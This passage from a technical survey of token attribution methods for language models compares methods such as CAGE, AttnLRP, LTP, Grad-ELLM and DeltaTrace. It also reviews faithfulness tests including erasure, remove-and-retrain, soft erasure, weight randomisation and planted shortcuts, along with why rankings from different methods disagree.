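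In the experiment on factual questions, the model's own words received 29% of the total credit, the question 25%, and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, especially the first token, an attention sink that draws a lot of attention but carries little content. Holding the model's own words fixed changed the ranking of the prompt tokens (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.63), so a user can't get the prompt-only map by hiding the model's words in the full map.

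These answers were at most 16 tokens long. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) reports that the share of credit going to generated text grows steadily as a model writes, so the problem is probably worse for long answers.

Nguyen describes a mistake that follows from this, called the self-attribution fallacy. A developer investigating an invented fact in a summary finds that most of the credit goes to the summary's preceding words, and concludes that the source document played no part. But the document may have led the model to write those words.

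Many methods for generated text ignore such indirect effects. They score the prompt separately for each generated token, discard the scores of the model's own words and add up the rest. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, this sum equals the scores for the log-probability of the whole response, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, instead trace credit back through the generated text. Their method, CAGE, first sets negative scores to zero and rescales the scores behind each generated token so that they add up to 1. It then passes on the share of every generated token g to whatever produced g:

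total(t, i) = A(t, i) + Σ_g A(t, g) × total(g, i)

A(t, i) is the direct share of prompt token i in generated token t, and the sum runs over the generated tokens before t. In an invented example that shows the effect with whole sentences, a prompt states that three tickets cost £8 each and that Sam pays with a £50 note. The model first writes that the tickets cost £24 in total and then answers that the change is £26.

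| | Ticket price | £50 note | "The tickets cost £24" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct share in "The tickets cost £24" | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Direct share in the answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Traced share in the answer | 0.64 | 0.36 | |

The direct shares make the note look three times as important as the price. Tracing adds 0.6 × 0.9 to the price and 0.6 × 0.1 to the note, which reverses their order. Explaining the log-probability of the whole response also credits the price, because the price makes the sentence about £24 more likely.

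Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. CAGE improved faithfulness scores by up to 40% on average compared with adding up direct scores. But it removes all evidence against an answer, because negative shares would make the totals unstable. Its rescaling also gives each generated token a total of 1, however weakly the earlier text determined that token. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction, not a description of the model's internal computation. FlashTrace, a faster method, also follows credit through generated tokens but stops after a limited number of steps, according to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026).

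### Methods designed for decoder-only models

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, adapted relevance propagation to the attention layers of large language models. Some earlier versions became numerically unstable at the softmax, while another stopped passing relevance through it. AttnLRP uses this rule, where x_i is an attention score, s_i the attention weight that the softmax computes from it, and R_i the relevance that reaches the weight:

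relevance of x_i = x_i (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j)

For example, scores of 2 and 0 give softmax weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If a relevance of 1 reaches the first weight and none reaches the second, the first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0. The other 0.76 goes to a constant term, because a softmax returns positive weights even when every score is 0. The saliency scores of the input tokens therefore need not add up to the output. *Revisiting LRP* finds that existing rules also lose relevance by ignoring positional encoding, the signal that represents each token's position in a transformer.

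Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, work backwards with a vector. A model computes a token's logit by multiplying its last hidden state by a vector that it stores for that token. Layer-wise target propagation (LTP) starts from this vector and converts it, layer by layer, into a vector t_i for each input position. The score is then a single product with the token's embedding:

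score_i = x_i · t_i

Inside each layer, LTP separates the content that moves between positions from the attention scores and gates that control how much moves, and by default it weights the two equally. It handles the softmax as AttnLRP does, so its scores don't add up exactly to the logit either.

Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan (2026) introduce in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, combines gradients with attention. An attention step adds up vectors v_i from earlier positions, with weights λ_i, into an output o. The score of token i in that layer is

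score_i = max(0, Σ_c (∂z/∂o_c) λ_i v_i,c)

where c runs over the dimensions of o. A token scores highly if it receives a lot of attention and its vector also raises the logit. The maximum hides any evidence against the prediction. Huang and Chan also replace the model's attention weights with rescaled similarity scores, because the real weights concentrate on very few tokens. This spreads the credit more widely, but the method then multiplies by numbers that the model didn't use.

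*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the log-probability of a whole response. It keeps the response fixed and runs the model twice, once with the real context and once with every context token replaced by the end-of-text token. It then divides the difference in log-probability among the context tokens. Like DeepLIFT, it uses multipliers in place of gradients, but it adds a rule for products, where DeepLIFT can lose completeness. For example, if an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, the product rises by 1.6. DeltaTrace credits the weight with its change times the average value, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the value with its change times the average weight, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The scores therefore add up to the full difference and keep their signs.

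Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use only the model's output probabilities. For a response r and a prompt p, the score of prompt token i is

score_i = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p with token i unknown) ]

The denominator is an average over every token that could fill position i, weighted by how well each fits the words on both sides. The model can't compute it directly, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to derive the weights from the next-token probabilities. This avoids having to choose an artificial mask. A negative score means that other tokens in that position would have made the response more likely. In one case, a small Llama model gave a muddled reply to a prompt that began with the label "Passage", and part of the label had a negative score. Replacing the label with "Sentence" produced a coherent answer. However,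 a word that the rest of the prompt implies will get a score near 0 even if the model uses it. The exact average also requires a lot of computation because it covers the entire vocabulary for each prompt token.

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik and colleagues (2026) argue that methods based on a straight-line approximation miss interactions between tokens in generated text. They add second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes, and a measure of the information lost when a token is masked.

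### How far the 2026 comparisons agree

Each of these three comparisons introduces a new method and reports that it did best on at least one measure.

| Comparison | Main models | Tasks | Existing methods included | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chan | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | film reviews, yes/no questions, questions about stories, biographies | attention, four gradient methods, value zeroing, ReAGent | Grad-ELLM |
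| Jantsch and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | factual completions, questions about a passage, film reviews | three attention methods, three gradient methods, information flow routes, DePass | LTP |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks | perturbation, ReAGent, context length probing, information flow routes, AttnLRP, FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |

Studies disagree about information flow routes, a method that traces the strongest connections through a model. Liang and colleagues found that it ranked second or third of seven methods on all 13 tasks in one deletion test. Jantsch and colleagues found that it did worse than random scores on two of three tasks. The two teams used different models and tests, and Liang and colleagues scored a whole response while Jantsch and colleagues scored a single token. Any of these differences might explain the conflict.

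AttnLRP's record is also mixed. Achtibat and colleagues reported that it clearly outperformed existing methods on Llama 2 and other models. Liang and colleagues used 13 longer tasks and the same deletion test, and found it less faithful than FlashTrace on every task and last of seven methods on four. ReAGent, which repeatedly replaces words and measures how the prediction changes, did poorly in both comparisons that included it, though Huang and Chan ran a reduced version to save time.

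Grad-ELLM's reported advantage is limited. It had the best average on a test that removes important tokens, but ranked seventh of nine methods (including random scores) on a test that keeps them. Its lead on the first test was 0.520 to 0.517 on one model. On the other it was 0.919 to 0.887, but without the yes/no question dataset, value zeroing and raw attention both had higher averages. Huang and Chan also picked the best-scoring number of layers for Grad-ELLM on each dataset and model, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

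LTP had a clearer lead on film reviews, with a combined score of 30.2 against 11.9 for the next method. On questions about a passage, the model's average attention scored 72.4, close to LTP's 74.8. DeltaTrace had the best (lowest) deletion scores on 10 of 13 tasks, and FlashTrace had the best on the other three. The deletion test measures the log-probability of the full response, the same quantity that DeltaTrace divides among the tokens.

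None of the three papers compares Grad-ELLM, LTP and DeltaTrace with one another, so we can't tell from them which is best. Shilpika and colleagues studied eight small models on seven prompts, mainly to explore what can be learned from their scores. *DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) reports that its method for classification far outperforms integrated gradients and SHAP. But it scored each method by how well it agreed with word rankings from GPT-4.1, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

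### Long prompts, sentences and passages

Running times differ far more than faithfulness scores. Huang and Chan measured the average time to explain one film review's label on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 |
| Gradient times input | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 |
| Value zeroing | 45.20 |

Value zeroing needs many forward runs, so its running time grows quickly with the length of the text. Jantsch and colleagues found that LTP took 129 seconds on a dataset of questions about passages, while DePass, which follows each part of the input forward through the model, took about an hour and a half.

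Memory is another limit. A prompt and response totaling 10,000 tokens have 100 million pairs of positions, and every attention head in every layer has a weight for each pair it can use. DeltaTrace recomputes these weights in small blocks and discards them, so its extra memory grows in proportion to text length. The arithmetic in ordinary attention still grows with the square of the length.

Tracing credit through generated text requires more computation, because CAGE needs a separate set of scores for each unit of output. Walker and Ewetz therefore use sentences as the units, so a 400-token response with 20 sentences needs 20 sets of scores instead of 400.

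A reader with a long prompt may also prefer scores for whole passages. Signed scores that add up to a measured difference, such as DeltaTrace's, can be summed over a sentence or passage. Leave-one-out scores can't be summed this way, because redundant words may each score 0 even when the passage matters. Gradient norms are never negative, so their sum tends to favour long passages. Liang and colleagues checked whether the top-scoring 10% of tokens covered sentences that the task's designers had hidden among distracting text. DeltaTrace recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of this evidence than FlashTrace.

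### Stating what a score explains

Nguyen argues that these scores have no fixed meaning until the user specifies five things, which together form an "attribution contract". For DeltaTrace's explanation of a full response, they are:

| Part of the contract | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|
| Score | log-probability |
| What stays fixed | the response and the rest of the prompt |
| Output | the whole response |
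| Generation process | one token after another |
| Tokens that can receive credit | the selected context tokens |

The generation process matters because some newer models, called diffusion models, fill in or revise a whole text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. A user could therefore ask which round settled the answer, which has no equivalent for a decoder-only model.

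Decisions inside the model can also be held fixed. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. As integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router can switch sub-networks, which causes jumps in the output that the gradient doesn't capture. With 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the output was 47%. Nguyen reduced it to 17% by using the router's choices for the real input at every step. A large gap on such a model therefore doesn't always mean that the user took too few steps.

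Nguyen doesn't say which contract to use, because that depends on what the user wants to know, and the only method Nguyen tested was integrated gradients, on short answers. The proposal does change how researchers should compare methods, because a fair test varies only the tokens that can receive credit, keeps everything else in the contract fixed and measures the same score. For a whole response, this means changing the prompt and measuring how likely the original response still is, since letting the model write a new response would measure something else.

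## Testing whether a saliency map is faithful

Most comparisons of saliency methods work by erasing tokens, since a model should do worse without the tokens it relied on. But erasing tokens can also change the output for other reasons. Researchers have responded by changing how they erase tokens, training models to cope with missing tokens, and designing tests that don't erase the top tokens.

### Removing the top tokens, or keeping only them

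DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two erasure measures that later studies widely adopted. Let x be the input, r the tokens that an explanation selects, and m the probability the model gives to the label it originally predicted:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a sentiment model labels a film review "positive" with a confidence of 0.90. Removing the four tokens with the highest saliency scores lowers its confidence to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Keeping only those four tokens gives a confidence of 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both results support the map, because confidence dropped by most of its original value without the four tokens and barely changed when all the others were removed.

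Sufficiency scores are easy to misread because lower is better. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses the scale so that higher is better, which turns 0.05 into 0.95. Comprehensiveness can be negative, which means the model became more confident in its prediction after the tokens that supposedly explained it were removed.

A map can score perfectly on either measure and badly on the other. In the two-word review from earlier, either "fantastic" or "superb" is enough for the full output of 1. A map that selects only "fantastic" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0 because "superb" keeps the output at 1. If the model needed both words, the same map would have a perfect comprehensiveness of 1, but its sufficiency would also be 1, which is as bad as possible.

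The number of selected tokens also matters, because selecting the whole review would give a sufficiency of 0. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the number in advance. They either select the average number of tokens that people marked as evidence in that dataset, or select the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results.

Scores also depend on the model. If a model classifies almost any text as positive with a confidence of 0.90, every selection of tokens will have a sufficiency near 0. Comparing the results with those for random scores guards against this. The table gives averaged results for BERT-based models on film reviews and on sentence pairs, where the model predicts whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

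| Method | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Sentence pairs: comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME did best on every measure, and attention had worse sufficiency than random scores on the sentence pairs. But LIME computes its scores from texts with words missing, much like the texts in the test, which may give it an advantage.

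Erasing several tokens together can also hide a score with the wrong sign. In the example above, comprehensiveness could be 0.60 even if the top-ranked token counted against "positive", provided the other three supported "positive" strongly enough. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed only the token with the largest absolute score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the score's sign implied. They tested nine explanation methods on five text-only tasks and one that involved answering questions about images, and found wrong signs to be a problem for most methods. Raw attention, which can't be negative, did worst. Multiplying attention by its gradient reduced the problem considerably. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not detect the wrong signs.

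### The out-of-distribution objection

When erasing tokens lowers a model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.30, the model may have relied on those tokens. Confidence may also have fallen because the erased text is out-of-distribution. Few texts in the training data had such gaps, so the model may process the erased text differently from the original. In that case, the fall in confidence is weak evidence of how the model reached its original prediction.

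Comparing the result with random erasure only partly controls for the effect of the gaps themselves, because some gaps do more damage than others. Removing a verb usually disrupts a sentence more than removing "the". A method that favoured grammatically essential words could therefore beat random scores without finding the words the model relied on.

Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three ways of erasing a token: deleting it, preventing the model from attending to it, and replacing it with a mask token. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one technique, but all three may be unfamiliar to the model.

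Another option is to fill the gap with real words. Shilpika and colleagues do this for one position at a time, averaging over every token that could occupy it. Testing the top four tokens together this way would mean averaging over every combination of four tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁰ such combinations.

### Retraining on erased text

Retraining makes the erased texts familiar to the model. Hooker and colleagues introduced this approach for image classifiers in 2019 under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text:

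1. Train a model and compute saliency scores for every text in the dataset.
2. Replace the top 10% of tokens in each text with the mask token.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure how well it performs.
4. Repeat with the top 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%, and compare the results with those for randomly masked texts.

One way to test a saliency map is to mask the words it scores highest and train a new model on the masked texts. If the scores are faithful, performance should fall further than it does when words are masked at random. The new model has learned from masked texts, so unfamiliarity with masking can't explain the fall.

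A poor result is harder to interpret because texts often contain redundant evidence. Madsen and colleagues give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a faithful method leads to "great" being masked, the new model can learn to use "liked" and perform just as well. Their version, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the saliency scores with each newly trained model before masking more tokens. If the new model relies on "liked", a faithful method should then rank that word highly. On an artificial problem with 16 inputs, four of which carried the same signal, the recursive version matched the ideal order of removal, unlike the original.

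They summarise the results in one number, the relative area between curves (RACU). It divides the area between the random curve and the method's curve by the area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked. Here is an invented example:

| Share of tokens masked | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random masks | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Accuracy, saliency masks | 90 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 50 |

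In units of one masking step, the area between the curves is 45 and the largest possible area is 80, so RACU is 45 / 80 = 56%. A score of 0 means the method did no better than random, and a negative score means it did worse.

Madsen and colleagues tested four methods on eight datasets, training each model five times. The models were an LSTM and RoBERTa, which are older and much smaller than today's. The table gives the RACU percentages for three of the datasets.

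| Method | Film reviews, LSTM | Film reviews, RoBERTa | Sentence pairs, LSTM | Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | Story questions, LSTM | Story questions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 29.8 | not tested | 36.5 | not tested | 77.7 | not tested |
| Gradient norm | 3.1 | 25.4 | 18.7 | 50.7 | 73.0 | 34.0 |
| Gradient times input | 28.4 | 16.9 | −10.7 | 41.0 | 53.9 | 22.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.5 | 35.1 | −13.9 | 56.7 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

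No method did best in every case. On the sentence pairs, integrated gradients came first on RoBERTa but did worse than random on the LSTM. Its score on the story questions was −27.9, with a wide 95% confidence interval (about −77 to −10) that is entirely below zero. Performance usually fell most when the first 10% or 20% of tokens were removed, which suggests that the methods identify the most important tokens better than they rank the rest.

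Retraining introduces another problem, because the masks can reveal the label. The saliency scores explain the correct label, so a method masks "bad" in negative reviews, where it supports that label, but may leave it in positive ones. The new model can then learn that a review containing "bad" is positive. This raises the model's performance and makes the saliency method look less faithful than it is. Madsen and colleagues argue that the leak can't make a method look more faithful, so it weakens their negative results more than their positive ones.

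Retraining also means that every measurement comes from a new model, which may use words the original ignored. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, the result applies to a type of model trained on a task and not to one particular model. The test therefore gives developers only indirect evidence of whether a map is faithful to a deployed model. Testing one method on one dataset at nine levels of masking, with five training runs at each level, also requires training 45 models, which is impractical for a large language model.

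### Training the model on masked inputs

If developers mask random tokens while training a model, it learns to work with missing tokens, and researchers can later erase tokens from its input without retraining the model each time. Madsen and others used this approach in 2024 when fine-tuning models (adapting already trained models to a task).

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* extends the approach to a model's main training. It introduces Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model from the company Guide Labs. The model learns by filling in masked tokens, and the share masked varies at random from none to all. When the developers later trained it to follow instructions, they masked tokens in the user's messages as well as in the replies. LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model, masked only the final reply at that stage. Masking the messages matters because a saliency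 map of a prompt depends on how the model handles missing prompt tokens.

Unlike the masks in ROAR, random masks don't depend on the label, so they can't reveal it. The test also applies to the model that people actually use. But it requires a model that was trained on randomly masked inputs, and most language models are trained only to predict the next token from complete text. Fine-tuning such a model on masked inputs would prepare it for erased text but would also change it, so the results would describe the fine-tuned version.

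### Soft erasure

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency split tokens at a cut-off score. Soft erasure uses the whole map by removing tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. Zhao and Shan introduced soft measures for generated text in 2024, partly to reduce the out-of-distribution problem.

The test needs a score s_i between 0 and 1 for each token. To measure soft sufficiency, a researcher keeps the embedding of token i with probability s_i and otherwise sets it to zero. To measure soft comprehensiveness, the researcher keeps it with probability 1 − s_i. The model then predicts the next token, and the researcher compares its probabilities q with the original probabilities p over the whole vocabulary, using the Hellinger distance:

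H(p, q) = √( ½ Σ_v (√p_v − √q_v)² )

This distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. Let D_0 be the distance when every embedding is zero, D_kept the distance when important tokens tend to stay, and D_removed the distance when they tend to go:

soft sufficiency = max(0, D_0 − D_kept) / D_0

soft comprehensiveness = D_removed / D_0

If D_0 is 0.5, D_kept is 0.1 and D_removed is 0.4, both measures are 0.8. Higher is better for both, although lower was better in the original definition of sufficiency.

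Soft erasure only partly answers the out-of-distribution objection. In Huang and Chan's formula, each random draw replaces whole embeddings with zeros, so the model still receives texts with gaps. They acknowledge that such inputs may differ from natural text. They also offer a version that keeps the attention weights from the original run fixed, so that changes in the output come mainly from the missing content rather than from shifts in attention.

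In January 2026 Huang and Chan identified a different flaw. Soft measures favour methods with high average scores, because the expected number of tokens kept in the sufficiency test is the sum of the scores. For example, two methods might rank the words of a ten-word text in the same order. One gives 0.9 to two words and 0.1 to the other eight, so the test keeps 2.6 words on average. The other gives 0.95 to the same two words and 0.5 to the rest, so the test keeps 5.9. The second method is likely to get better sufficiency because the model sees more of the text, and better comprehensiveness because that test removes more words.

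Their measurements on long film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B show how large the effect can be:

| Method | Expected number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores outperformed every method except Huang and Chan's own Grad-ELLM, which also kept many words.

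Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each map so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens. For example, an α of 0.5 changes scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 to 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which raises the average from 0.28 to 0.43 and keeps the order the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

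After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency of the nine methods on both Llama and Mistral, as expected. Comprehensiveness improved less clearly, since random scores still matched or beat three real methods on average on each model. On one model, they even had the highest comprehensiveness on short film-review sentences. On sufficiency, most methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top words badly. The correction removes one unfair advantage, but it doesn't establish that the corrected scores measure faithfulness.

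### Randomising the model's weights

Another way to test a saliency map is to change the model rather than the input. Adebayo and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They computed a saliency map, replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the map. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't be explaining what the network learned. Maps from plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method for images, barely changed when they randomised the upper layers.

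For text, a researcher can compare how a method ranks tokens before and after randomisation. A method that highlights the longest words might produce a sensible-looking map, because long words often carry content, but it would fail the test because its ranking would stay the same.

The test can rule out a method that ignores the model, but passing it is weak evidence that a method describes the model correctly. Any method whose scores vary with the weights will pass, even if the scores are otherwise meaningless. Partial similarity between the two networks' scores is also hard to interpret. With gradient times input, for example, tokens with large embeddings may score highly in both networks if the embeddings keep their trained values. The original results come from older image models, so they don't show which methods would fail on a current language model.

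### Planting a known shortcut

The most direct test is to train a model whose reason for a prediction is already known. The invented tokens described earlier come from such a test, in which Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of shortcut:

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | One invented token means label 0 and another means label 1. |
| Token in context | The same tokens determine the label only if a third invented token is also present. |
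| Ordered pair | Both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label. |

Real models learn similar rules. For example, sentiment models trained on film reviews can learn to rely on ratings such as "7 / 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review.

To create an example, the researchers sampled a text, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For rules that need more than one token, they also put single shortcut tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't rely on one token alone.

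They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, BERT's accuracy was at least 99.7% and the LSTM's at least 99.8%. Models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so the other words in those texts didn't predict the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.6 percentage points or less on average. They also tried test texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, in case ordinary words had been contributing, and got very similar results.

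Two numbers measure how well a saliency method finds the shortcut. Precision is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the ranking you have to go, on average, to find all the shortcut tokens. If a method ranks the two tokens of an ordered pair first and sixth, precision is 50% and the rank is 6.

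Bastings and colleagues tested BERT on short film-review sentences in which a single token determined the label, and found that the gradient norm identified that token far more often than integrated gradients with a zero baseline did. Madsen and colleagues got the opposite order when they applied Recursive ROAR to RoBERTa on sentences from the same collection. Integrated gradients, also with a zero baseline, had a RACU of 32.9%, compared with 26.1% for the gradient norm. The two studies used different models and computed the gradient norm differently. They also measured different things, since Bastings and colleagues tested whether a method finds one decisive token, while Recursive ROAR tests whether it finds the evidence spread across ordinary sentences.

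Madsen and colleagues consider planted shortcuts the most valid of the other tests they reviewed, because the researcher has good grounds for knowing the right answer and doesn't have to interpret the model's response to erased text. But they note that a model may behave quite differently on texts without a shortcut. A method that passes is a good choice for a developer who suspects that a model relies on particular words, but it may still fail on ordinary predictions. The results also cover only BERT and the LSTM, both older classifiers.

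### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, August 2026) turns the requirements behind these tests into two explicit conditions. It requires a faithful attribution to satisfy both for a stated set of interventions, such as replacing tokens with masks.

Agreement means that the attribution predicts what each intervention will do. If the output actually changes by Δ and the scores predict a change of Δ̂, then

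|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. Suppose a saliency map gives "fantastic" a score of 2.4, and masking the word lowers the logit by 2.1. The error is 0.3, which is acceptable if the tolerance is 0.5. This is stricter than comprehensiveness, which rewards a large fall in confidence whether or not the scores predicted its size.

An intervention is valid if the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. Masking a token is therefore valid for a model trained on masked text, but not for one trained only on complete text. Requiring validity makes the out-of-distribution objection part of the definition of faithfulness.

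Whether a saliency map is faithful depends heavily on the set of interventions used to test it. In the two-word review, the leave-one-out scores are faithful for removing either word alone but not for removing both, because the scores add up to 0 but removing both words lowers the output by 1.

Steerling-8B satisfies agreement most clearly for concepts, which are topics or ideas such as "gradient descent". Its final step computes a logit by adding a contribution from each concept and a remainder. Changing one contribution at that step changes the logit by exactly the same amount, so ξ can be 0. After instruction training, concepts accounted for an average of 89% of the total size of the contributions, including concepts the model learned without predefined labels. For the labeled concepts, another language model rated how well the associated words matched the label, giving an average of 3.81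 out of 5.

On seven general benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% before instruction training, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so these scores don't show how much performance was lost by making Steerling-8B interpretable.

The evidence for Steerling-8B's token scores is weaker. The model computes them using integrated gradients, with the mask token as the baseline. Completeness ensures that the scores add up to the change in the logit when masks replace all the scored tokens, apart from numerical error, but a single token's score may not match the effect of masking that token alone. In the two-word review, integrated gradients give each word a score of 0.5, although removing either one alone has no effect.

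The paper also doesn't fully establish that its token scores are valid. During training, the model receives either a mask or a real token, never an embedding partway between them, yet the paper describes the path from one to the other as consisting of states the model was trained on. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern concepts, so they don't show whether the token scores are faithful. A direct test would be to mask individual tokens in Steerling-8B's prompts and compare each change in the logit with the token's score.

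## Why saliency methods disagree and what they cannot show

Erasure tests and planted shortcuts check a saliency method against the model's behaviour. A simpler check is to run several methods on the same prediction and compare how they rank the words. The rankings often differ, for several possible reasons.

### How far the rankings differ

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. The last two approximate Shapley values; Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT. They trained an LSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on two datasets of film reviews and three in which the model compares two sentences or two questions. They then explained predictions for 500 test examples from each dataset.

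They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of words in the text:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. The average tau between methods was 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, excluding comparisons between a method and its own SHAP version. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.11 means two methods put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

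The table shows some of the fuller results from Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*.

| Methods compared | Long film reviews, LSTM | Long film reviews, DistilBERT | Question pairs, LSTM | Question pairs, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
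| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The saliency methods agreed closely only for the LSTM on film reviews. This may be because the LSTM came closer to adding up the contributions of separate words on that task, and many saliency methods agree when a model does this. To decide whether two questions mean the same thing, a model has to combine words from both, so there is more room for the methods to differ.

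Kendall's tau can make two maps seem more different than they look, because it gives the order of unimportant words as much weight as the order of important ones. If two methods rank the same word first in a 20-word text and order the other 19 at random, their average tau will be only 0.10. In one film-review sentence from the 2022 study, almost all the methods highlighted "technically" and the heat maps looked broadly alike, but the average tau was 0.01. However, Neely and colleagues cite work by Krishna and others that found widespread disagreement even among the top-ranked features, in text, images and tables of data.

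### What disagreement proves

Two methods can measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong, as leave-one-out and integrated gradients do on the two-word review. Neely and colleagues argue that a ranking captures only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, so many rankings of the same text may be equally faithful. They conclude that users can't treat the methods as interchangeable.

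Results from You and colleagues support this view. On long film reviews, they found that CP-LRP agreed only weakly with leave-one-out. They then removed words from BERT's input in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and measured the gap between the model's outputs. A larger gap means the scores better separate important words from unimportant ones. The gap was 6.75 for CP-LRP and 3.14 for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out therefore did worse when many words were removed, even though it measures the effect of removing a single word exactly.

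Some methods disagree even when they try to answer the same question. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, yet their average tau on DistilBERT was about 0.09. If both use the same baseline, at least one of them must be a poor approximation. The settings may also contribute to the disagreement. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline for methods that needed one. Bastings and colleagues found that integrated gradients with that baseline did well on short sentences but badly on long reviews.

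Some methods also produce nearly the same ranking whichever label they are supposed to explain. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) computed Kendall's tau between the maps for two different labels. The correlation was close to 1 for raw attention, attention rollout (which combines attention weights across layers) and a partial version of LRP, but below 0.05 for several methods that use gradients of attention. A high correlation is not always a fault, because when a model has only two labels, the gradients of their probabilities are negatives of each other and so have the same norm.

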